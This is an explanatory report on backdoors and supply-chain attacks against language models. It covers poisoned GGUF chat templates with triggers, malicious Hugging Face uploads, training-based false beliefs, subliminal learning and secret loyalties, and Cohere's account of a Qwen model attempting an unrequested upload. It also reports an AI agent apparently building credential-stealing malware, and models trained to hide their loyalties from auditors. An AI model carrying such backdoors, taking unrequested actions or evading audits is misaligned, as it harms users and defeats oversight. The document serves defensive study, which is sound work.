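Attackers also have an easy way to distribute the file. Developers usually release models at full size, and volunteers then compress them for ordinary computers. Most compressed models use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template into one file. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) points out that few users read the template, even if they scan the rest of the download for malicious code.

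### Success rates in the laboratory

Fogel and colleagues tested models with 1 to 72 billion weights from seven families. They ran each model with a clean template and a poisoned one, testing each template with and without the trigger. The triggers were phrases that people already add to their prompts, such as a polite request for precision, so the attacker would not have to send the victim anything.

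In the first test, the hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers. One model, for example, said the capital of Australia was Sydney. Accuracy averaged 15% but varied widely between models, from 0.2% for the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights to 67.6% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion. Unless the trigger and the poisoned template were both present, no model's accuracy moved by more than six percentage points.

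In the second test, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. On average, the models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and 67% when they had to encode it. They never included the address without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results in all four programs the researchers used to run them.

Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way. Among the Llama models, success on the visible address rose from 39% at 1 billion weights to 100% at 70 billion, which fits their argument. But some small models from other families also reached 100%, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not established the cause.

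Results for agents were more mixed. AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as banking and travel booking, measures whether an agent carries out the attacker's goal, while Agent Security Bench measures whether it uses a malicious tool. The table gives attack success rates with the poisoned template.

| Model | AgentDojo, trigger | AgentDojo, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger |
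|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 8 billion weights | 60.9% | at most 0.8% | 83.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion weights | 68.9% | at most 0.8% | 33.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 19.2% | at most 0.8% | 15.8% | 7.0% |

GPT-OSS picked the malicious tool 17.2% of the time even with a clean template. Qwen3 usually failed to carry out the attack on AgentDojo because its reasoning covered only the user's task or it ran out of tokens before acting. Fogel and colleagues expect that a better-prepared instruction would close most of the gap. This is plausible because they gave the other two models ready-made details for the malicious action, but they did not test it on Qwen3.

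Without the trigger, the three agents' completion rates on ordinary AgentDojo tasks were 3 to 7 percentage points lower with the poisoned template than with a clean one. If the two templates really produce identical text in this case, the difference must come from variation between runs.

The researchers also attacked two working agents. The attack on a shopping agent was triggered when card fields appeared on the checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent test card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. When a developer asked the second agent, a coding agent, to prepare a web application for release, it added the attacker's script without mentioning it.

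Defences against prompt injection did little. On AgentDojo, marking tool results as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction doesn't arrive in a tool result. On Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. Fogel and colleagues did not test two other defences. A filter that examined the text after the template had run would at least have a chance of detecting the instruction, and limits on an agent's permissions apply wherever an instruction comes from.

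### Comparison with poisoned training and prompt injection

Fogel and colleagues compare the three kinds of attack. In their account, poisoned training survives a restart but takes many resources and requires access to the training process. Direct prompt injection takes few resources but requires access to the running model and doesn't survive a restart. A poisoned template takes few resources, survives a restart, and requires only the ability to publish a file.

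The description of templates is fair, but the other two descriptions are too simple. The attacker in Hu's experiment only had to get documents into the training data, and Zeng's team found that AI agents could put a backdoor in a model's weights for under $30. Injected text can also persist after a restart if the agent saves it to memory.

The comparison doesn't establish which attack works more often. AgentDojo normally delivers the attacker's goal through emails and web pages, so the researchers could have tested a template against an ordinary injection on the same tasks, but they don't report doing so.

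Researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face to check whether a poisoned template would reach the public. They published the scan result for one of them, which passed without a warning. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for deciding which downloads to trust.

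### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. People had downloaded the models 2,428 times by the next day (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

An account called Mir2k published two of the models, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a region that programs for running models never read. The trojan could steal passwords, record the keyboard and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the templates were clean when the account uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November, and that on 26 November the account replaced them with templates that told the model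 to begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. A review at upload would have found nothing wrong with the templates.

The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. It published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. When the user's message contained a phrase common in everyday questions, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, and nobody has reported how often such a small model follows that instruction. The smallest model in Fogel's tests produced the visible web address in 39% of triggered answers, and running a script takes more steps than producing an address.

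Düzgün is an individual researcher, so independent confirmation matters. Cornelißen queried Hugging Face on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled them for breaching its content policy (*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). Cornelißen also found a timdedid model still available on Ollama, another public model library. The model's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, matched the one Düzgün had published for a malicious file.

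These checks confirm that the files existed and that Hugging Face considered them a breach of its rules, but they don't independently confirm what the files do, since Cornelißen did not download the Ollama model. None of the reports describes anyone repeating the full scan or the analysis of the trojan, so both still depend on Düzgün's work.

The number of victims is unknown. Düzgün's article does not support the "2400+ Victims" in its title, since it says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the template that activates it, and loading any of the five files did not by itself infect a computer. But downloads continued after Düzgün's count and had reached 2,807 by 28 November, according to Faisal.

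Faisal says the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so five malicious models is about one in 45,000. The true number could be higher, because Fogel and colleagues describe several ways to disguise a malicious template from a scanner that looks for known patterns, and a scan of templates and hidden files can't find a backdoor in the weights. The risk is also uneven, since all five models were advertised as "uncensored" or similar, meaning somebody had removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. Cornelißen notes that such versions often don't come from the original developer.

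### Fake models that steal credentials

JFrog reported a different attack on Hugging Face on 24 November. An account had published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but the model's settings file made the loading software run the attacker's Python programs before reading any weights. The programs collected passwords and access keys from the machine and sent them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Five hours later, the account published a second fake model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

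According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and tested the attack. The person directing it remains unidentified. The agent tested the first model on its own machine, and the malware published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from real victims.

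Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware that runs as soon as somebody loads the model in an unsafe way, even if nobody ever asks the model a question. A poisoned template or a backdoor in the weights does damage only if the model writes something harmful and an agent or a person acts on it. Restricting an agent's tools can therefore limit the damage from a template or a backdoor, but not from code that runs on loading, because that code doesn't go through those tools.

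The first fake model's template contained a different kind of attack. It tried to break out of the software that processes templates and run commands on the computer. ThreatRoundup notes that a sandbox around the template blocks this. The sandbox would not stop the timdedid attack, because that attack only adds text to a conversation, which any template is allowed to do.

### Which defence catches which attack

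| Defence | Code that runs on loading | Trojan attached after the weights | Poisoned template | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors format | Stops code in pickle files, but not separate Python files | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Comparison with the developer's files | Shows the added code | Shows the added data | Shows the added lines | Shows a change, but not always what it does |
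| Reading the template | Finds only code in the template | May find the command that starts it | Usually finds it | Doesn't find it |
| Clean rebuild with the same weights | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it if the new template is clean | Copies it |

Safetensors would have stopped Mir2k from attaching a trojan this way, because its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end. But a safetensors model still has a chat template, usually in a separate file. It can also come with Python programs, which normally run only if the user turns on a setting to trust the publisher's code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face software library, that let a malicious repository bypass this safeguard and run code.

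Comparing whole files is less useful for GGUF models made by volunteers. Compression changes the stored numbers, so even an untampered copy doesn't match the original. But the template is still readable text, so a developer can compare it with the official version line by line. Fogel's poisoned templates added fewer than ten lines.

Fogel and colleagues consider this comparison impractical on a large scale because many companies change their templates for good reasons, and every change would raise an alarm. But their own count suggests that a hub could do it, since they found only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files. People could review each of these once and then check only new ones. Checking a single download is easier for a company, and some programs let it supply its own reviewed template instead of the one in the file.

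The check must cover the exact version in use, since Mir2k changed its templates days after uploading the models. Recording the file's hash makes later changes detectable. Cornelißen cautions that an unchanged hash doesn't mean a file is harmless, and that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes many models.

Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, can also rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data and malicious template. This fully repairs the file if the attack was only in the packaging, but the weights stay the same, so any backdoor in them would remain.

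### Where an attack enters and where it acts

A poisoned template enters through the model supply chain and acts on the context. The other cases combine the two in different ways:

| Attack | Where it enters | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a GitHub issue | Text that the agent reads at work | The agent's context |
| Poisoned web text | Pretraining data | The model's weights |
| Injection that misleads a teacher agent | A page that the teacher reads | The student model's weights |
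| Poisoned template | The model's files | The context, on every call where the trigger appears |
| Code that runs on loading | The model's files | The computer that loads them |

A company has to guard the point where an attack enters, but repair the part of the system where it acts. Like a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned template can reach everyone who downloads a model and last as long as they use it. Yet an operator can remove the template by replacing a short text, without retraining the model. Persistent bad behaviour therefore does not prove that somebody altered the weights. To find the cause, an investigator can run the same weights with the developer's official template and an empty memory. If the behaviour stops when only the template changes, the template was responsible.

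## Training that changes a model's beliefs, preferences or loyalties

Most of the backdoors described so far make a model do one harmful thing, such as running a command or sending out data. People who consider a compromised model worse than a prompt injection often fear that training could also change how an agent reasons and what it decides over months of work. Experiments partly support that fear. Researchers have trained models to believe false facts, to favour particular animals, and to side with a chosen politician in a narrow range of conversations. Nobody has yet shown a model that pursues an attacker's goal across different tasks and chooses its own methods. A prompt can also change a model's reasoning, but the effect is easier to undo.

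### A triggered action, altered judgement and a lasting aim

For a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a company, the simplest thing an attacker could train into the model is a triggered action, such as paying a false invoice whenever a certain phrase appears. The experiments by Hu, Boisvert and Syros are good evidence that training can produce such actions.

An attacker could also alter the agent's judgement so that it rates one supplier's offers slightly higher than they deserve. This bias needs no special phrase to trigger it, because it applies whenever the agent compares that supplier with another.

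If the agent had a lasting aim, it would try to make the company depend on the supplier. It might write requirements that only this supplier can meet, leave notes that steer later purchases, and buy fairly during an audit. The attacker would not have specified any of these steps. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* uses this to distinguish secret loyalty from a backdoor, in which the attacker fixes the behaviour during training. A secretly loyal model judges for itself when and how to act. An agent usually starts each task without remembering the last one, so a lasting aim would also require stored notes, or a disposition so consistent that the agent's actions across separate runs form a plan.

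### Banerjee's compromised coding agent

Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats all of these as attacks on AI integrity. A system has integrity if nobody has changed its model, training data or infrastructure secretly or without permission. He divides the attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is somewhat easier to notice because test scores fall, although he grants that an attack might harm real work without lowering them. Subversion ranges from political bias through backdoors to secret loyalties.

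His main example is set in 2028, when AI agents write nearly all new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company and study how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned data designed to pass the filters. The resulting coding agent adds subtle security flaws to American projects, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed code. When the company discovers the attack nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe, so the victims have to rewrite it.

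In this story, the intelligence officers have the long-term plan. The model only has to write flawed code when it recognises an American project, a triggered action repeated millions of times. An attack can therefore do lasting damage without giving the model a long-term goal. Replacing the model would prevent new flaws but leave the old ones in place, much as OpenClaw stayed on developers' machines after Cline had dealt with its agent.

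Banerjee thinks testers might well notice a backdoor that responds to any American project. He worries more about an obscure trigger phrase that attackers insert into software projects they have already broken into. Attackers who can edit a project could add the flaws themselves, so the backdoor's main advantage there would be that its flaws look like an AI's ordinary mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a backdoor with two triggers, such as an American project and the name of a company that the developer's tests never mention.

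### False beliefs from a prompt and from training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) directly compared prompting a model with changing its weights in *Believe It or Not*. They tested 24 false facts, one at a time, on Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective. For training, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The invented documents resemble the declarations that gave Hu's models their backdoor.

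The researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the false fact but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the false fact in a prompt and models trained on it both used it in most of these tasks, unless it was absurd. This is evidence that text in the context can change a model's reasoning even when its weights are not compromised.

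Trained beliefs held up much better under challenge than prompted ones. In one test, the researchers told the model that some of its training was false and that it should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the belief for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the belief, while trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convert their opponent. The exceptions were beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. An attacker would probably have more success training a model to believe a plausible claim about an obscure company.

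A belief that comes from a prompt can also usually be traced to it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when an ordinary Qwen3-8B model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. A reviewer reading the answer or the model's reasoning would see what had influenced it.

Training can remove that clue. The two researchers wanted a model for safety tests that would accept any fact placed inside a special tag, so they fine-tuned one on documents about thousands of different facts. On simple questions about facts that were new to the model, the share of answers that used the fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. An attacker who controlled a model's training could use the same method to make it unusually likely to believe text injected later. However, models trained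 this way abandoned the inserted facts under pressure more often than models trained on one particular fact.

A belief trained into a model is present in every task, whereas injected text influences an agent only while that text is in its context or saved notes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who reads the training documents about cakes would see what they teach. Banerjee relies on two lines of research in which the training data looks harmless.

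In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes on a trait to a student model through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They told a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. The student often came to prefer the same animal. Banerjee notes that this works only if teacher and student share a base model. An attacker would therefore need a compromised version of the developer's own model and a way to get its output into the developer's training data.

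The effect is real but seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset. An unaltered Qwen 2.5 model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, this rose to 50.4% with a medium-sized adapter but only to 10.3% with the largest. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

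The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, mattered even more. When both training and testing used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers. When the test used Qwen's usual prompt instead, the same model mentioned them in 0.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait.

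Agents may still be at risk, because a company often gives its agent one fixed system prompt and may well use the same prompt in fine-tuning, the condition in which the effect was strongest. Adapters are also a common way to fine-tune a model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the adapter explanation covers those results. However, the replication tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, which are very different from a tendency to act against a user.

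Inductive backdoors rely on what a model already knows. In Banerjee's account, researchers at Truthful AI and MATS, two AI safety organisations, fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as liking Wagner and being born in Austria. No single fact identifies him, but the model adopted his persona and became harmful in many other ways. The researchers also trained a model on the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the aims of that film's evil Terminator. The training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so a filter had nothing obvious to detect.

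This shows that training can change a model's whole character in response to one detail. But both examples rely on a famous figure whose story the model had already learned. An attacker who wants an agent to favour a little-known supplier has no such story to use, and would probably have to teach the preference more openly.

Phantom Transfer, the fine-tuning attack mentioned earlier, may be closer to practical use. The researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced, but according to Banerjee and Aarne, the model still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

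### The weak case against the Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network is the best-known alleged attempt to change models' opinions through public text. Its roughly 150 websites have published millions of articles, apparently for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, drew attention to the network by reporting that chatbots were repeating its claims.

Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat its test. In a later preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few references to Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions with few reliable sources. The study attributes those references to gaps in coverage, which a chatbot with web search fills with whatever it finds. If that explanation is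 right, the articles influenced answers through the context, as Pliny's posts may have done with Grok 4, and not through training.

Developers can also filter such text out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers screened Russian-language data for state propaganda. The paper cites the French agency VIGINUM, which exposed a coordinated network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites in 2024.

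There is better evidence that state media can influence a model once it is in the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites work that found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training collections. Further training on that material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Propaganda in training data can therefore change a model's opinions, but nobody has shown that the Pravda network's text has done so.

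Banerjee worries least about political bias because it appears consistently, so evaluators can detect it by asking many political questions and checking which way the answers lean. The number of questions they need depends on the size of the bias.

### A slight preference across 1,000 purchases

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 purchases, and suppliers A and B make equally good offers each time. A fair agent would choose A half the time. After an attacker tampers with its model, the agent chooses A 55% of the time.

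A manager who reviews one purchase from A will find a reasonable choice with a reasonable explanation, because A's offer really was as good as B's. The purchase is only slightly more likely from the biased agent than from the fair one:

0.55 ÷ 0.50 = 1.1

If the manager initially thought there was a 1% chance that the agent was biased, this purchase should raise that estimate to about 1.1%. Reviewing every purchase would not help if the manager judged each one separately, since all 1,000 would pass.

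Counting them together gives a different result. The biased agent buys from A about 550 times, compared with 500 for a fair agent. Chance alone would make a fair agent's total vary, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

The total of 550 purchases is 50 more than expected, a difference of 3.2 standard deviations. A fair agent would reach 550 less than once in 1,000 such batches. A sample of 50 purchases would be nearly useless, because the expected difference is only 2.5 purchases and the standard deviation is about 3.5. The company would need to count roughly 620 purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level.

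At $2,000 each, the extra purchases would be worth $100,000 to the supplier. Even after detecting the bias, the company could not identify the 50 purchases that should have gone to B.

Real suppliers differ in price, quality and delivery times, so a total of 550 might be fair. The company could replay the same purchases with the suppliers' names exchanged and count how often the agent's choice follows the name. It could also run the purchases through a clean copy of the original model and compare the choices. Either test is easy if the company suspects this particular supplier, but much harder if it doesn't know what to look for.

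The supplier could also produce this preference through prompt injection, by hiding a sentence on its product page telling agents that its goods are the most reliable. Reviewing a single purchase could be enough to reveal the injection, because the sentence would be in the record of what the agent had read. The bias would end when the page changed or the agent stopped reading it. With altered weights, the records contain no such sentence, and the preference continues until somebody replaces or retrains the model.

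Banerjee and Aarne doubt that many attackers would do this for money. They consider a similar scheme, in which an attacker makes a model too optimistic about certain investments, and conclude that it would take too much effort and that the model's influence would be too unpredictable. That seems right for a supplier hoping to make $100,000 from one customer, but the supplier of a popular model could make that much from each of many customers.

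### An experiment with a covert loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, its principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first models designed to test the idea.

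Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit one politician if acted on, and the model encouraged extreme action. The model refused in similar conversations where the user didn't hold these views, and in conversations about a different politician.

In new conversations of the first kind, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. The contrasting examples were essential for this precision, as a model trained without them encouraged extreme action in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively.

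The loyalty was much harder to teach than a simple backdoor. With the same training method, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase every time after fewer than 900 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. They also diluted the poisoned examples with more ordinary conversation, to about 3% of the data, and the loyalty still appeared 55.5% of the time. But the models saw the poisoned examples as many times as before, so this doesn't show that a few examples are enough.

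The results were less clear outside the prepared conversations. When an automated auditor given full details of the loyalty tried to provoke it, each of the three models showed it in 40% to 50% of its 20 runs. But the untrained version of the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs, presumably because it generally went along with extreme requests.

This is evidence that training can make a model's judgement favour a chosen person, but not that it can create a lasting aim. The models only talked and had no tools. Their loyalty applied to one kind of situation and produced one kind of response. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when to act or what to do.

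Attempts to train subtler loyalties have had mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to show hidden behaviours, one of which, out of 14, was slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All their versions based on Llama 3.3 70B showed the trained behaviour more than the original model did. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) then tested whether versions based on the smaller Qwen3-14B showed the behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model. Six of the 13 models failed, including the pro-Russian one. It may still have a slight preference, since a bias like the purchasing agent's could easily fall below that threshold.

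The closest case in a commercial product involved no known attacker. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to the research agenda, Musk's company xAI, which developed Grok, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

### Banerjee's worst case and its two assumptions

Banerjee considers a secretly loyal and highly capable AI the most severe long-term threat. His argument depends on two assumptions: that developers can reliably train a particular disposition into a model, and that anybody else would have difficulty proving the model has it. If both hold, an attacker could install a loyalty that nobody would find. He thinks both are plausible but is fairly uncertain.

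In a follow-up post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee adds that the model must be able to do serious harm. He expects models to gain this ability when AI can train its own successors, because a secretly loyal model could then behave well for years and pass its loyalty on to the models it trains.

The assumption that an attacker can train a sophisticated loyalty into a model has only partial support. Banerjee cites Lamerton and Roger's models as a sign that a loyalty can be trained without changing a model's other behaviour, but training those models took tens of thousands of examples, many of them written to prevent such changes. Banerjee and Aarne also find it unclear whether poisoned pretraining data, which an outsider can supply, is precise enough to create a sophisticated loyalty. An attacker who plants a loyalty nine months into a year-long training run must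 also make it survive the last three months, so the model would have to resist correction.

Lamerton and Roger tried five simple questioning methods to prove that a model was loyal to a politician. None worked when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured. When the auditor knew the politician's name and asked directly, the three main models admitted the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers, and models that hadn't been trained to be loyal never did. The researchers describe detection as low, but an auditor needs only one confirmed admission to prove the loyalty.

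Banerjee estimates that about 25 people, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of hostile states, are likely enough to be a compromised model's principal that they deserve priority. Asking a model 30 questions about each of them would take little compute. Those questions would have exposed Lamerton and Roger's main models, but perhaps not a more careful attacker's. An attacker could train a model not to confess, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with theirs.

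Banerjee's most practical suggestion is to give the same work to models from different developers, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. He expects this to fail if one company gets so far ahead that no other developer has a comparable model, and he thinks such a lead is more likely than not. The purchasing agent's company would not have that problem, because a much less advanced model can compare two offers for the same supplies.

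## The Qwen upload attempt: backdoor or training fault

When a commercial model misbehaves, outsiders have to infer the cause from its behaviour, unlike researchers who planted a backdoor themselves. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that it had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model made by Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malware. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a cloud address in Beijing, and failed only because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection. The evidence shows that the model took an unsafe action nobody had requested, but it doesn't establish a backdoor. A fault left over from training is more likely.

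### What the model did

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Willison (2026) describes it as an early preview of the design for Alibaba's next generation, with 125 billion weights, 6 billion of them active at a time. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that people had downloaded it more than three million times within about two months of its release.

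Many companies run open-weight models such as Qwen on their own servers because they believe their data then can't leave those servers. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October, presents the upload attempt as a reason to doubt this. Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents a security analyst's tasks. The model had to write a rule to detect an attack in which curl, a common file-transfer program, downloads a script that the machine then runs.

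Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) goes through the trace, the run log that Cohere released. In one turn, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the machine's network settings and sent the upload request. It also requested the server's response code, which would have shown whether the upload had worked.

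In its written reasoning for the same turn, the model had decided to send a short acknowledgement and use no tools. It was replying to an earlier exchange that had never taken place. Cohere finds such invented exchanges in about 1% of the model's first replies but could not connect them to the upload. The upload occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's evaluations. When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

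A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the upload attempt. It would have been more likely to catch the backdoored coding models that Syros and colleagues built, because those models mostly did not attack when trained without written remarks about the trigger.

There is good evidence that the Qwen model started an action nobody had requested, but not that it had a particular destination, that data got out, or that somebody intended it. Wes (2026) separates these four claims in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*.

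### An unrequested action

Several developers disputed even that, according to *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026). One argued that the model had followed its instructions, since the assignment was about curl. Another, who writes detection rules for a living, said that testers often run a harmless version of an attack to get a baseline. A third suggested that the model was trying to see what the activity would look like in the logs.

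These are reasonable guesses about why the model used curl, but the task still didn't call for an upload. Franzen points out that Cohere asked for a rule about downloading and running a script, which an upload does not imitate. Antipov (2026), in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин*, adds that writing the rule required neither inspecting the machine nor going online. The model could have tested its rule by downloading a harmless file from the same machine.

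The claim rests on Cohere's own logs. Cornelißen notes that Cohere published only one trace, which ends before the result of the upload request.

### 52 destinations in 64 replays

To find out what had prompted the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own trace and an unfinished command, a technique called prefilling, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that in 23% to 36% of continuations, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, though its sandbox contained none.

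Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist of suspicious destinations rose from 0.5% to 23%. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model, and the increase in web addresses supports their objection. A command to save a download makes little sense without an address, so almost any competent model would supply one.

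The second pair looks less dramatic after allowing for this. If both pairs are shares of all continuations, then watchlist hosts made up this proportion of the addresses:

before: 0.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 13%
after: 23 ÷ 92 = 25%

The proportion roughly doubled, while the raw figure rose 46-fold. Cohere replies that the original upload happened without prefilling. That is true, but the prefilled tests can't show how often the model would attempt an upload without it.

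The security company Check Point ran its own replays, published as Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes, it cut the recorded upload command off just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. The model produced 52 different hosts, some of them invalid and some apparently on a local network. Since each of the other 51 hosts must have appeared at least once, even the most frequent one can't have appeared more than 13 times:

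64 − 51 = 13

No destination accounted for more than about 20% of the replays. Each replay kept everything the model had read before the upload, including any trigger, so a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which teaches a model one exact command, should have produced the same address far more often. The replays are fairly good evidence against a fixed destination, but they don't rule out a backdoor that taught the model to try any outside address it could generate.

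Check Point also replayed an earlier part of the trace, where the model checks which programs are available. Swapping the order of two program names changed how often the model then wrote a curl command that used the network. Such sensitivity to an irrelevant detail is common when a model is continuing a familiar pattern of text, though a deliberate backdoor could be that fragile too.

Wes objects that all these replays begin after the model has started using a tool, which is too late to test the decision that matters, whether to start at all. Check Point acknowledges this limit. Its 64 replays can show where an upload might go, but they don't measure how often a model asked to write a detection rule will attempt one.

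### Whether data could have left

Nothing got out of Cohere's sandbox. Franzen reports that the upload was only a fixed test string, without the file list or network settings the model had just read, so it would not have contained private data anyway.

Cohere warned that on an ordinary developer's laptop, the request would have reached the foreign server before anybody noticed. It would probably have reached Alibaba Cloud, but the storage bucket it was addressed to may not have existed at the time of the test. When Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, queried the address after Cohere's announcement, the service replied that no bucket of that name existed. Cohere has not established who controlled the bucket, if anyone did.

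An unused address is still a danger. Le Recul points out that somebody else could claim it. That person would then receive whatever other copies of the model sent there, without having tampered with the model.

### Sabotage or accident

A model could learn this behaviour by accident during training. Developers train agents in sandboxes, and Alibaba's may well run on Alibaba Cloud. If that training routinely involved moving files to a storage bucket, the model could occasionally do the same elsewhere. Cohere accepts this as one of two possible explanations. The other is that somebody built the behaviour in deliberately.

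The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a Cohere model that wrote addresses from Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models pick up strange habits in training and sometimes try to break out of their sandboxes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

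The details of the upload fit an accident better than a theft. A thief would want the victim's files, but this model sent a meaningless string, apparently to storage that did not exist, and produced different addresses when Check Point replayed the command. The best argument for sabotage is that an intruder would also send a test string and check the response to find out whether data can leave the machine. But a single probe with no theft after it is weak evidence of a plan.

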